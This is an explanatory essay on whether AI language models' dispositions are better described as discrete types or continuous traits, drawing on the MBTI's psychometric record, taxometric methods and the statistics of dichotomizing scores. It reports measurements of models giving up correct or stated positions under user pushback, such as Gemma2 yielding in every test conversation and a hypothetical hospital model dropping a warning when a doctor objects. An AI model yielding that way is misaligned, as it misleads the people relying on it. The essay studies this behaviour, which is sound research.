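# Types or traits: how to describe the dispositions of AI models

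## What are types and traits, and what makes a measurement of them good?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They differ in ability, meaning how well they write code or answer exam questions, and in how they tend to behave. For example, two models might get the same marks on every exam, but when a user tells them their opinion is mistaken, one abandons it and the other keeps it. Exam marks don't capture that difference, so researchers have borrowed two methods from personality psychology. One sorts models into named types, as the Myers-Briggs test does with people. The other places each model on a scale from firm to yielding.

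Two real models come close to this. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, tested ten small models with the Model Temperament Index (MTI), which gives each model both a letter code and a set of scores. In one test, the model states an opinion and the user pushes back for five turns, beginning with polite disagreement and ending with a challenge to the model's competence. Google's Gemma2 9B gave way in every conversation, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B never did. The two are about the same size (9 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Jeong did not show that they are equally able. An earlier paper in the same series, *Model Medicine* (2026), claims more generally that models with identical benchmark scores can behave in radically different ways once people use them.

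### A letter or a number

Gemma2 and Qwen3 differ in a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A disposition is different from an ability. A model might keep repeating its first answer because it cannot follow a five-turn argument, and that would not show firmness. Jeong tries to separate disposition from ability by checking that a model can perform a behaviour before setting up a conflict and scoring what the model does. The definition of a disposition should also include the conditions, because "yields to users" is too loose to check, while another researcher could test "drops a stated opinion within five turns of disagreement".

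A type is a category to which a model either belongs or does not. A trait is a dimension on which models differ by degree. The same behaviour can be described either way. Mistral 7B, another of Jeong's ten models, changed its opinion in 70% of the conversations. Described by trait, it has a score of 0.70. Described by type, it is a G, for "Guided", because its score is above Jeong's cut-off of 0.60. A model that scores below 0.30 is an I, for "Independent", and one that scores in between is marked with a dash.

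A score like that should have an error margin. Jeong's table of results gives none, but we can roughly estimate one. Every model's rate is a multiple of 0.1, and Mistral kept its position for an average of 2.57 turns before changing it, which is 18 divided by 7. Both facts fit a test of ten conversations in which Mistral changed its position seven times. If we treat those conversations as a sample of the many that Jeong could have written, Wilson's formula for proportions gives a 95% margin of about 0.40 to 0.89. So the letter is G, but the margin around the score of 0.70 extends well below the cut-off.

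Jeong's system has three more letters, for how much a model's output shifts with its circumstances, how much effort it puts into the relationship with the user, and how well it performs under stress. Together the four letters form a type code. Gemma2 is AGCT and Qwen3 is AICT, so their codes differ only in the letter for compliance.

Both types and traits have long been used to describe people. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire with roots in the work of the psychiatrist Carl Jung, sorts people into 16 types using four either-or letters, the first of which is E for extraverted or I for introverted. Many people know their four letters, though psychologists have long doubted that the types are sound. The Big Five, the standard trait model of human personality, scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Many people score near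 the middle on each trait.

The word "type" is ambiguous. Someone who calls Gemma2 a Guided model may only mean that the label is convenient, say for choosing a model to run a help desk. Or they may mean that a real boundary separates Guided and Independent models into two different kinds. The label can be convenient even if no such boundary exists. Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, points out that a clinic can classify people as psychopaths and non-psychopaths whether psychopathy is a distinct condition or the far end of a continuum.

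A real boundary between types shows up in data. Ruscio gives the example of a crowd with equal numbers of men and women, where we record each person's height, voice pitch and sensitivity to non-verbal cues. Among the shortest people, who are mostly women, pitch and sensitivity are unrelated. The same is true among the tallest, who are mostly men. But at middling heights the sexes mix, and the two measures rise and fall together because women tend to be higher on both. A graph of the strength of that link against height therefore has a peak in the middle, even though men and women overlap a lot on all three measures. If people differed only by degree, there would be no reason to expect the peak.

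Clustering algorithms, which group similar cases, can't replace this kind of test. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, warn that these algorithms impose categories on the data instead of testing whether any exist. They discuss conditions such as ADHD, and the best evidence they found suggests that ADHD is a continuum. They still think the diagnosis can be worth having because it gives people access to services and to accommodations at school.

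### Which thing has the disposition?

When a language model is tested, there is doubt about who is answering, which is seldom the case with people. To understand why, it helps to know a little about how developers make these models.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which make up most of its billions of parameters and get their values from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the job himself, the model has to represent what each of them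 wants.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers have the model reply in dialogues with a user, and adjust its weights to make the replies they prefer more likely. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines "the Assistant", one of the many characters the model learned to portray in pre-training. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

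The system prompt and the temperature also affect a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, such as an instruction to answer only questions about train tickets. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks another. A configuration is a model together with its system prompt, sampling settings such as temperature, tools and conversation history.

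So a score could describe the weights, the configuration, or the character that the model is playing. Philosophers debate much the same list. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would have the mind, if a language model involves one at all. One candidate is the model itself, which David Chalmers and others reject because identical weights behave so differently in different contexts. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation. Jonathan Birch considers the lasting conversational partner an illusion, because too little connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, since the model carries a great deal of internal information forward from token to token. They add two candidates based on characters. One is the stretch of a conversation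 during which the model plays a single character, and the other is the machinery that produces that character wherever it appears.

This problem shows up in ordinary answers, whether or not one believes in machine minds. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a prompt describing it as a researcher and asked who it was. It replied that it was a researcher. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had gradually drawn another model, Qwen 3 32B, into talking as if it were conscious, and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the model's stored record of its earlier replies, shifting it back towards the Assistant, and all ten answers became "language model". The weights stayed the same throughout, but a personality questionnaire would quite likely have given different results before and after the change.

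Jeong defines an agent as a "Core" (the weights and architecture) plus a "Shell" (the system prompt, temperature, tools and conversation history), so a new Shell makes a new agent. An agent in this sense is the same thing as a configuration. The definition is practical because nobody can observe how weights behave without some prompt and some temperature, so every score comes from a configuration, whether or not the researcher says which. Jeong's ten profiles come from the default system prompt at temperature 0, so they don't show whether Gemma2 would still give way if a system prompt told it to stand its ground.

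### Reliability

A score can come from either a self-report or a behavioural measure. A self-report is a model's answers to a questionnaire about itself, for example how far it agrees, from 1 to 5, with "I stick to my opinions". A behavioural measure scores what the model does in a task or conversation, such as the five turns of pushback. Jeong presents the MTI as behavioural, although two of its component measures also use the model's own ratings.

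Either kind of score has to be reliable, which roughly means that it stays about the same when nothing relevant has changed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms of reliability.

Test-retest reliability is how closely a test's scores match when someone repeats it. If Qwen3 takes the pushback test on Monday and again on Friday, with the same version and settings, the two scores should be close. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely scores match across differently worded versions of the same test. Replacing "I think you're mistaken" with "I don't believe that's right" should change a model's score very little. Internal consistency is how consistent a model's answers are across the items meant to measure one trait. A model that accepts "I am an extrovert" should reject "I am an introvert", which is a reverse-keyed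 item, meaning that agreement counts towards the low end of the trait. Lin cites work in which models accepted both. This is a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale (or one labelled option) regardless of the question.

Researchers usually express reliability as a number from 0 to 1. For established human questionnaires Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common range, and a recent Big Five questionnaire reaches 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks. The number matters because noise in a test hides whatever relationships the test might have revealed. In the standard formula,

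observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome).

If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with a perfectly measured outcome cannot be expected to exceed √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the trait it measures completely determines that outcome.

A language model's test-retest reliability depends on its temperature. At temperature 0, the same prompt gets almost exactly the same reply every time, so the setting almost guarantees near-perfect reliability. But many people use these models at higher temperatures, and Lin notes that the conditions with the best reliability may be the least typical of ordinary use. A perfect retest at temperature 0 also doesn't show how the replies would change if the prompt were reworded.

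### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular interpretation of it. It is a property of the interpretation, not the questionnaire, so a test that is valid for people may not be valid for a model. Lin gives the example of a model that endorses "I worry about the future". In people, anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and no one has established that current language models have either. The model may give the same answer every time without that answer being a measure of anxiety.

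The broadest form is construct validity, the whole body of evidence that a score reflects the attribute it is meant to measure. For the pushback test, that would mean showing that Gemma2's 1.00 reflects a readiness to give up opinions under pressure rather than, say, a habit of treating each new message as a fresh instruction. Lin describes one strict account, which requires that the attribute exist in the thing under test and that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

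The other forms of validity are narrower and supply evidence for that larger argument. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, as when models that yield in the pushback test also yield when a user hints at a wrong answer to a factual question. Discriminant validity is the absence of a link with things the test isn't meant to measure, so a score for yielding shouldn't simply track skill at mathematics. Jeong cites the lack of any clear relation between scores and model size as evidence of discriminant validity, though size is only a stand-in for ability. Criterion validity is a link with an outcome that people care about for its own sake, such as how often a model in a hospital drops a correct warning because a doctor objects.

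Reliability limits how valid a measurement can be, but does not make it valid. Lin compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it shows the same maximum reading every time, but the reading gives very little information about the water. Similarly, a model that picks "agree" for every item on an extraversion scale will get the same score every week. If half the items are reverse-keyed, that score will be exactly in the middle and look like a moderate, balanced personality.

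## Why do human type tests have a poor validity record?

The four-letter codes in Jeong's system resemble those of the MBTI, which researchers have been testing since the 1950s. The MBTI rests on the claims that people keep their type, that the letters divide people into distinct groups, that the four scales cover the main differences between people, and that you can learn something useful about a person's life from their type. Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

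### How Briggs and Myers built the test

Katharine Briggs (1875–1968) had a degree in agriculture and no training in psychology. Around the time of World War I, she developed her own system of personality types, largely from reading biographies, according to The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the MBTI. When Jung's *Psychological Types* came out in English in 1923, Briggs saw that his theory resembled hers but went much further, so she dropped her own and studied his.

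Jung thought that people prefer to take in information either by sensing, which relies on concrete facts, or by intuition, which looks for patterns and possibilities. He also thought that they prefer to make decisions by either thinking or feeling, and that they lean towards either the outer world (extraversion) or the inner one (introversion). Briggs and her daughter, Isabel Myers, added a fourth pair, judging (liking to have matters settled) and perceiving (liking to keep options open). A type takes one letter from each pair, as in ISTJ or ENFP, with N standing for intuition because introversion already has the I.

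Myers produced the first version of the questionnaire in 1943, hoping it would help women entering wartime jobs find work that suited them. Over the next decade she tried it on more than 5,000 medical students and 10,000 nurses. Commercial sales began in 1975, and by 2018 the test had users in 115 countries.

Hicks (1984), in *Conceptual and Empirical Analysis of Some Assumptions of an Explicitly Typological Theory*, explains how the older versions turned answers into letters. Each answer adds points to one side of a pair, and the score is

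preference score = 2 × (larger total − smaller total) + 1.

Someone with 14 points for extraversion and 11 for introversion is therefore an E with a score of 7. Because of the added point, nobody can score zero, even with a tie. Myers gave people with tied totals an I, an N or a P, and on the thinking–feeling scale she gave men a T and women an F. Ties were rare (about 2.3% on the sensing–intuition scale in one teenage sample), but the rule shows that the test was designed to put everyone on one side. Myers considered the direction of a preference more important than its size, so an E with a score of 7 and an E with 51 count as the same type.

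### Do people keep their type?

The best-known criticism of the MBTI is that half of the people who take it twice get a different type. The figure spread through a 1993 article by the psychologist David Pittenger, *Measuring the MBTI… And Coming Up Short*, which reported that as many as 50% of people change type within five weeks. The Myers-Briggs Company traces the figure to a 1979 study of how mood affects people's answers. That study used a version of the questionnaire that the company replaced in 1998, so it is fair to object when people apply the figure to the current test.

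The company's own numbers are better, but not by much. In the manual for the 1998 version, 65% of people kept all four letters after four weeks, and 93% kept at least three. So 35% got a different type the second time, which is a lot for a theory in which each person has one true type.

Single letters are more stable than whole types, because a type changes when any one of its four letters does. If each letter independently had a 90% chance of staying the same on a retest, the whole type would stay the same about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), which is close to the 65% figure.

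The scores behind the letters are even more stable. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* gives results for 1,721 adults who took a recent version twice, between 6 and 15 weeks apart. Test-retest reliability was 0.81 to 0.86 on the four scales, about as good as the Big Five questionnaire in Lin's review. Capraro and Capraro (2002) collected reliability figures from published studies that used the MBTI and also found them generally strong, with some variation.

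The thinking–feeling scale is the least reliable. When researchers pooled three retest studies, its reliability was 0.61, while the other three scales reached 0.75 or more. These numbers are rough because most participants were college students and the studies differed considerably.

Much of the evidence on the newer versions comes from the publisher. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, gathered 193 studies of the 1998 version, with 57,170 participants, and found no retest studies outside the manual. The Foundation replies that the review missed several from the early 2000s. The critics hardly need independent data, though, because the publisher's own figures already show that the scores are reliable and the types much less so. A small change in score is enough to change the letter of someone near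 the cut-off.

### Do the scores form two humps?

If everyone is either an extravert or an introvert, one might expect scores to form two humps, one on each side of the scale. Some early samples seemed to show this. Lord (1958), in *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, devised a statistical test of whether such humps could be due to chance and applied it to a large sample of undergraduates. The data on all four scales were compatible with a single hump. The apparent humps were therefore not good evidence for types, although the result doesn't prove that there was only one hump.

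Reports of two humps returned when researchers began to score the MBTI with item response theory, which estimates a person's position on a scale from their whole pattern of answers and gives more weight to the more informative questions. Bess and Harvey (2002), in *Bimodal Score Distributions and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator: Fact or Artifact?*, traced the humps to a setting in the scoring software. The software approximated each continuous scale with a small number of points, 10 by default. Bess and Harvey scored about 12,000 people from leadership programmes with 10 points and then with 50. With 50, the two humps disappeared and most people were near the middle.

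Hicks had already argued that looking for humps is a poor way to look for types. This seems right, because two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so a distribution with one hump can easily contain two real groups. Hicks suggested checking instead whether the relationship between scores and something outside the test changes suddenly at the midpoint. If people just on the Type A side of a scale for competitive, impatient behaviour had far more heart attacks than people just on the other side, while the most extreme Type A people had no more than the mild ones, it would be reasonable to speak of two kinds of people, whatever the shape of the distribution.

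Hicks tried this with 104 employees of a rural school system in the American South. Intuitive types are supposed to be more comfortable with second-hand, abstract information, so Hicks expected them to read more books. Participants estimated how many books they read in a year, and Hicks checked who had a card at the public library. Hicks found no two-humped distribution. But both measures changed sharply at the midpoint of the sensing–intuition scale, and one of them also changed sharply at the midpoint of the extraversion–introversion scale.

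This is some of the best evidence that the MBTI's boundaries might be real, but it isn't very strong. The sample had only 52 people on each side of the scale, so few of them could have been close enough to the midpoint to show whether there was a jump there or just a steep slope. Hicks also cites older studies with mixed results. In one, verbal scores on the SAT (a college entrance exam) stayed flat across the sensing half of the scale and rose across the intuitive half. The pattern changed at the midpoint, but the rise also means that the strength of a person's intuitive preference mattered, which favours a continuous score. Hicks concluded only that types deserved further study with suitable methods.

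### What do taxometric tests find?

In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues began to circulate technical reports on how to tell categories from continua. Meehl suspected that vulnerability to schizophrenia was a real category, and he wanted a way to check that did not depend on finding two humps in the distribution of scores. They developed the taxometric method, which looks at how several measures of the same thing relate to each other.

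The crowd of men and women in the previous section illustrates one procedure, MAXCOV (short for "maximum covariance"). A formula shows where the peak in that example comes from. If we take a slice of the crowd in which everyone has a similar height, a share *p* of the slice are women, and pitch and sensitivity are unrelated within each sex, then

covariance of pitch and sensitivity = p × (1 − p) × (sex difference in pitch) × (sex difference in sensitivity).

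The covariance measures how strongly pitch and sensitivity rise and fall together. The term p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when half of the slice are women, and 0.09 when 10% or 90% are. So the covariance is largest in the slice where the two groups are most evenly mixed.

Another procedure is MAMBAC, "mean above minus below a cut". The researcher ranks people by their score on one measure, tries every possible cut, and plots the difference between the average scores on a second measure above and below each cut. If there are two groups, the difference is largest at the cut that separates them best, so the graph looks like a hill. If people lie on a continuum, the difference is largest near the ends, where the cut separates a few extreme people from everyone else, so the graph looks like a bowl.

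In *Are Jungian Preferences Really Categorical?*, Arnau, Green and colleagues (2003) applied both procedures to the MBTI and two other questionnaires based on Jung's theory. They found no sign of a real category in any of the three, and the preferences behaved like continuous dimensions.

There was a weakness in the taxometric research of that period. Researchers usually judged the graphs by eye, and a measure with lopsided scores can produce a peak even when there are no types. A method from 2007 largely fixed this. The computer generates artificial data that resemble the real data in features such as skew and correlations. One set comes from a model with two groups and another from a model with a continuum. The researcher then runs the same procedure on all of them and checks which artificial curve is closer to the real one:

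fit index = distance from continuum curve ÷ (distance from continuum curve + distance from two-group curve).

If the real curve is 0.02 away from the continuum curve and 0.06 away from the two-group curve, the index is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25. Values below 0.45 favour a continuum, values above 0.55 favour a type, and anything in between is ambiguous. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the index, averaged over several procedures, was correct 99.4% of the time.

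The change in method greatly reduced how often studies supported a type. *Dimensions over categories*, by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, collected 502 taxometric findings about personality, mental disorders and other subjects. Of the findings that did not use the index, 58% supported a type. Of the 317 that did, 17% supported a type, 76% supported a continuum and the rest were ambiguous. A 2012 review by Haslam and two co-authors had found a similar gap. The original researchers had reported types in 38.9% of cases, but the review estimated the true rate at 14%.

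Types are even rarer in personality. Of 102 findings that used artificial comparison data, only four supported a type, and two of those concerned sexual orientation, which psychologists seldom treat as a personality trait. Haslam and colleagues call personality types "perhaps mythical". They list some plausible categories in other areas, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, so the method can find categories. But most of these results have been independently replicated only once.

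Arnau and colleagues published their work on Jungian preferences before the taxometric method was improved in 2007, and by 2018 nobody had repeated it with the newer method. Their result is still informative because the older method tended to find types too often, yet it found none here. Taxometric tests can also miss a category with very few members. This may matter for rare disorders, but it is hardly a problem for extraverts and introverts, since each group should contain a large share of the population.

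The Myers-Briggs Company responds to these criticisms by saying that the MBTI sorts people by preference and does not measure how much of a trait they have. The company compares this to handedness, since most people use both hands during the day without being ambidextrous. It also compares the MBTI to a pregnancy test, which sorts people into two groups and does not measure degrees of pregnancy.

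The handedness comparison answers one criticism. Someone who acts extraverted half of the time could still clearly prefer one side, so middling scores on a Big Five questionnaire don't refute the theory. But the MBTI's questions are supposed to be about preference, and its own scores show no boundary between the two sides. Doctors can confirm a pregnancy with a scan, but there is no similar check on whether someone is "really" an introvert.

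The company also points out that it used latent class analysis to choose and score the questions in the 2018 version. That method assumes that people fall into separate groups and assigns each person to one, so, like the clustering algorithms that Toffalini and colleagues warn about, it can't show that the groups exist.

### What do the four scales measure?

Even if the types aren't real, the scales might still measure something worthwhile. In *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator From the Perspective of the Five-Factor Model of Personality*, McCrae and Costa (1989) gave the MBTI and a Big Five questionnaire to 267 men and 201 women aged 19 to 93, and also collected ratings from people who knew them. Each of the four MBTI scales correlated with one of the Big Five traits. The correlations below are for the men's self-ratings, without minus signs because these depend only on which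 end of a scale counts as high.

| MBTI scale | Closest Big Five trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | Extraversion | 0.74 |
| Sensing–intuition | Openness | 0.72 |
| Judging–perceiving | Conscientiousness | 0.49 |
| Thinking–feeling | Agreeableness | 0.44 |

The first two correlations are high for two different questionnaires, and suggest that the MBTI and the Big Five measure nearly the same thing. The last two are lower. A correlation of 0.44 means that the thinking–feeling scale and agreeableness share about a fifth of their variance.

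Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, sad or easily upset, is the one trait with no counterpart in the MBTI. Two people with the same four letters can therefore differ greatly in how much they worry, which matters a lot to them and to anyone who works with them. Leaving neuroticism out makes it easier to say that no type is better than another. A longer research version of the MBTI included a scale for comfort and discomfort, which overlaps with neuroticism, but that scale does not affect the four letters.

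McCrae and Costa concluded that the MBTI measures four fairly independent dimensions and that Jung's theory is either wrong or badly captured by the questionnaire. They recommended interpreting the scores through the Big Five instead. Their verdict is much milder than the common one that the MBTI measures nothing. Erford and colleagues also support the milder view, having found in their review that answers within each scale were consistent, with coefficients of about 0.85 to 0.92, and that the scales agreed well with similar scales from six other personality tests.

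The Myers-Briggs scales correlate with the Big Five, which is evidence that they measure something. The Myers-Briggs Company cites these correlations as evidence that its either-or pairs are not artificial, but they can't settle that question, because a scale can correlate with extraversion whether or not there is a boundary in the middle of it.

The theory also implies that the effect of one letter in a type depends on the others. Introversion is supposed to give a person depth and concentration, for example, but what an introvert concentrates on should depend on whether they prefer thinking or feeling. In statistical terms, the scales should interact. Hicks looked for such an interaction in the book-reading study and found only weak signs of one. Without interactions, "INTJ" is just shorthand for four separate facts, though finding interactions wouldn't prove that types exist, since continuous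 traits can interact too.

### Do types predict anything?

In 1991 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the MBTI in its book on methods for improving human performance, *In the Mind's Eye*. The committee judged the extraversion–introversion scale sound because the scale agreed with similar measures and not with unrelated ones. It found weaker evidence for the sensing–intuition and thinking–feeling scales. It also concluded that there was not enough well-designed research to justify using the MBTI in career counselling.

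The Myers-Briggs Company largely accepts this. It describes the test as "descriptive, not predictive", and agrees that no evidence shows some types doing better than others in particular careers. It also quotes an ethical rule against making job applicants take the test to screen them out.

Still, a test that is called descriptive needs evidence too, because descriptions can be wrong. The company itself defends the test by pointing out that, as the theory predicts, some types are more common in certain occupations, such as ISTJs in accounting. This is evidence that the scores are related to something outside the test, though all 16 types appear in almost every occupation. It doesn't favour types over traits, since the same pattern would appear if accountants tended to score higher on a continuous scale of orderliness.

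Some defenders propose a different standard, "experiential validity", which roughly means that people find the results useful for understanding themselves. The Foundation refers to a 2018 article by Moyle and Hackston that makes the case for it. Many people enjoy the MBTI, and a workshop that gets colleagues talking about how they like to work may well do some good. But people are too easily pleased with descriptions of themselves. In the 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, which each believed was written for them individually. On average, they rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5. To show that the types themselves cause any benefit, one would have to compare workshops that use people's real types with workshops that use random ones.

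Stein and Swan (2019), in *Evaluating the Validity of Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Theory*, argue that the theory behind the questionnaire conflicts with known facts, contradicts itself in places and is difficult to test. The idea of a "true type" illustrates the difficulty of testing it. If someone comes out as an INFP in March and an ISFP in April, a believer can defend the theory by saying that one of the results missed the person's true type. To test the theory, we would need a way to find out a person's true type other than asking them, which the theory doesn't provide.

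### The best case for human types

Other human types could still be valid even though the MBTI's failed. Briggs and Myers started from a theory and drew the boundaries between their types in advance. One could instead start with data on people and look for clusters.

In *A Robust Data-Driven Approach Identifies Four Personality Types Across Four Large Data Sets*, Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018) looked for types in Big Five questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. A standard clustering method suggested more than four groups, but the researchers suspected that many were spurious. They shuffled the scores to break up any real combinations of traits, and kept only the clusters that contained more people than expected from the shuffled data. Four clusters remained, and they recurred across the data sets. The researchers named them average, reserved, self-centred and role model. Role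 models were low in neuroticism and high in the other four traits.

This is far better evidence than anything behind the 16 MBTI types, because the clusters had to stand out from comparison data that contained none. But Gerlach and colleagues were looking for combinations of traits that are unusually common, which is a weaker requirement than a boundary between types. Clusters can exist without gaps between them. Many people in the data fall between the four clusters, and the four type names don't describe them well.

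Freudenstein, Strauch and colleagues (2019) raised a similar objection in *Four Personality Types May Be Neither Robust nor Exhaustive*, doubting both that the four clusters are stable and that they cover the population. The second doubt is especially damaging to a system that aims to give everyone a type, as the MBTI does, but matters less if the aim is only to point out some common combinations of traits.

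Types might still predict how people's lives go even if they have no sharp boundaries. Developmental psychologists often sort children into three types. Resilient children cope well with stress, overcontrolled children are shy and anxious, and undercontrolled children are impulsive. Jens Asendorpf's *Head-to-Head Comparison of the Predictive Validity of Personality Types and Dimensions* (2003) found that continuous dimensions predicted outcomes better than these types when the outcomes were measured at about the same time as personality. For outcomes years later, the dimensions lost most of their advantage.

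Asendorpf and Denissen (2006) came to a similar conclusion after following children from preschool into early adulthood. One possible explanation is that a detailed score includes a lot about a child's current behaviour that will change by adulthood. A rough label such as "overcontrolled" leaves out those details, so it loses less predictive accuracy over time. If so, types can be a reasonable choice for long-range forecasts about children, but the same researchers' results favour dimensions for describing current behaviour.

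## What is lost when a score is turned into a letter?

People who retake the MBTI often get a different type even though their scores change little. The same problem affects any test that cuts a continuous score in two, including tests of AI models, and fairly simple mathematics shows how large it is.

### How a reliable score gives an unreliable type

Suppose we measure many models twice on a scale from firm to yielding. We assume that the two sets of scores are normal (they follow a bell curve, separately and together), and that the cut-off is at the median, so half of the models get each letter. If *r* is the test-retest reliability, meaning the correlation between the two measurements, then

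chance of the same letter twice = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*.

We can see why the formula involves an angle by expressing both scores in standard deviations from the average. The second score is then *r* × (first score) + √(1 − r²) × (noise), where the noise is independent of the first score and has the same spread. If we plot each model as a point, with its first score on the horizontal axis and its noise on the vertical axis, the points form a round cloud. The first letter changes at a vertical line through the centre of the cloud, and the second letter changes at a tilted line through the centre. Models between the two lines, in a pair of opposite wedges, get different letters on the two occasions. Because the cloud is round, the share of models in the wedges is the wedges' share of the full circle, which is arccos(r)/π. Subtracting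 that from 1 gives the formula.

*Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities*, a page from the statistics software company SAS, credits Sheppard (1898) with the formula for the chance that both scores are below average, 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), where r is the correlation between them. Doubling it gives the chance that both scores are on the same side of average.

With a reliability of 0.8, the chance that a model gets the same letter on a retest is 0.5 + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 0.795, so about one model in five changes its letter. For a four-letter type code, if the four scales are independent, the chance that all the letters stay the same is 0.795⁴, or about 0.40.

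| Reliability of each score | Same letter twice | Same four letters twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.747 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.795 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.856 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.899 | 0.65 |

Even if each of the four scales has a respectable reliability of 0.8, a model's type changes more often than not. For 90% of models to keep all four letters, each scale would need a reliability of about 0.997.

Real tests won't match these figures exactly. The share of people who kept their MBTI type, 65%, is higher than the roughly 41% to 47% that the formula predicts from reliabilities of 0.81 to 0.86, although the numbers being compared come from different versions of the test. People also get the same letter again more often when the cut-off is away from the median, because most of them are then on the same side of it. That agreement is partly uninformative, just as a test for a rare disease can give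 consistent results by almost always being negative.

Turning a score into a letter keeps the errors in the original score and adds a new one, by treating everyone on the same side of the cutoff as equal. Some researchers defend the practice as a way to remove noise, because they trust the score to show whether someone is high or low but don't trust its exact value. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) checked this with 10,000 simulated people. A score with a reliability of 0.80 became a letter with a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60, depending on how one defines the true value that the letter should reflect.

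The same thing happens with real data. Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022), in *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, describe 288 children whose parents twice rated nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3, one or two weeks apart. The reliability of the total was 0.83. When the researchers reduced each rating to "symptom" or "no symptom", it fell to 0.74. When they applied the official criteria to get a yes-or-no diagnosis, only 34.6% of the children who met the criteria the first time did so again the second time.

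### Most errors are near the cut-off

The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the errors in a test's scores (Harvill, *Standard Error of Measurement*, 1991). Suppose that a model's true score is 0.28, the standard error is 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.30, which is one of Jeong's. The cut-off is then (0.30 − 0.28)/0.05 = 0.4 standard errors above the true score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model will score above the cut-off and get the wrong letter on about 34% of tests. If we test it twice, the two letters will differ 45% of the time.

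A "repeat" here has to mean a new set of equally suitable prompts, since a model at temperature 0 would answer the old ones almost identically.

The risk of a wrong letter falls quickly as the true score moves away from the cutoff. About 16% of repeats land on the wrong side for a true score of 0.25, about 2% for 0.20, and practically none for 0.10. A letter is therefore very reliable for some models and close to a coin toss for others, but readers can't tell which from the letter alone.

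*Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees* (Rudner, 2001) adds up these risks over a whole population. One example is a 50-question exam with a high reliability of 0.92 and a pass mark at about the 40th percentile. The exam classifies 88.5% of people correctly, but it fails 8.5% of those who deserve to pass and passes 15.8% of those who deserve to fail. The overall accuracy doesn't show this last figure, which could matter a lot if the exam were, say, a check on whether a model is firm enough for hospital work.

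### A letter predicts less than a score

Suppose a firmness score has a correlation of 0.40 with how often a model stands by a correct warning when a doctor objects. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) shows that splitting a normally distributed score at its median multiplies its correlations by about 0.80, so this one falls to 0.32. The share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 16% to about 10%, a loss of 36%.

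The multiplier is the correlation between the score and the letter. On a bell curve, the upper half averages 0.798 standard deviations above the middle, and the lower half averages the same distance below it. If we code the two letters as +1 and −1, the correlation between letter and score is therefore √(2/π), or about 0.798. The letter is related to the outcome only through the score, so we multiply this correlation by the one between score and outcome to get the correlation between letter and outcome.

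For a cut-off anywhere else,

multiplier = h / √(p(1 − p)),

where *h* is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off and *p* is the share of cases above it. At one standard deviation from the average, the multiplier is 0.66 and the letter keeps only 44% of the explained variance. Researchers sometimes choose an extreme cut-off to pick out the clear cases, but this makes the letter a worse predictor over the whole population.

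The loss also means that studies need more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a study needs 84 cases if it uses scores and 133 if it splits them at the median. This would be a serious problem for a study like Jeong's, which has only ten models.

Cutting the outcome in two as well, for example into "safe" and "unsafe", loses still more. MacCallum and colleagues point out that the correct result is then 2 × arcsin(correlation)/π, which is closely related to the same-letter formula, and that Cohen was mistaken in assuming one could multiply by 0.80 twice. The two methods hardly differ for weak correlations. A correlation of 0.40, for example, becomes about 0.26 with either.

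Researchers who turn two scores into letters can also find effects that don't exist. MacCallum and colleagues give an example in which two scores correlate at 0.50, and the second is related to the outcome only because it is related to the first. When they analyzed the full scores, they correctly found that the second had no effect of its own. It had a statistically significant effect after they cut both scores at the median, because the cut removed detail about the first score and the second letter still carried some of that detail through the correlation. Researchers studying type codes might likewise conclude that two letters affect safety when only one of the underlying traits does.

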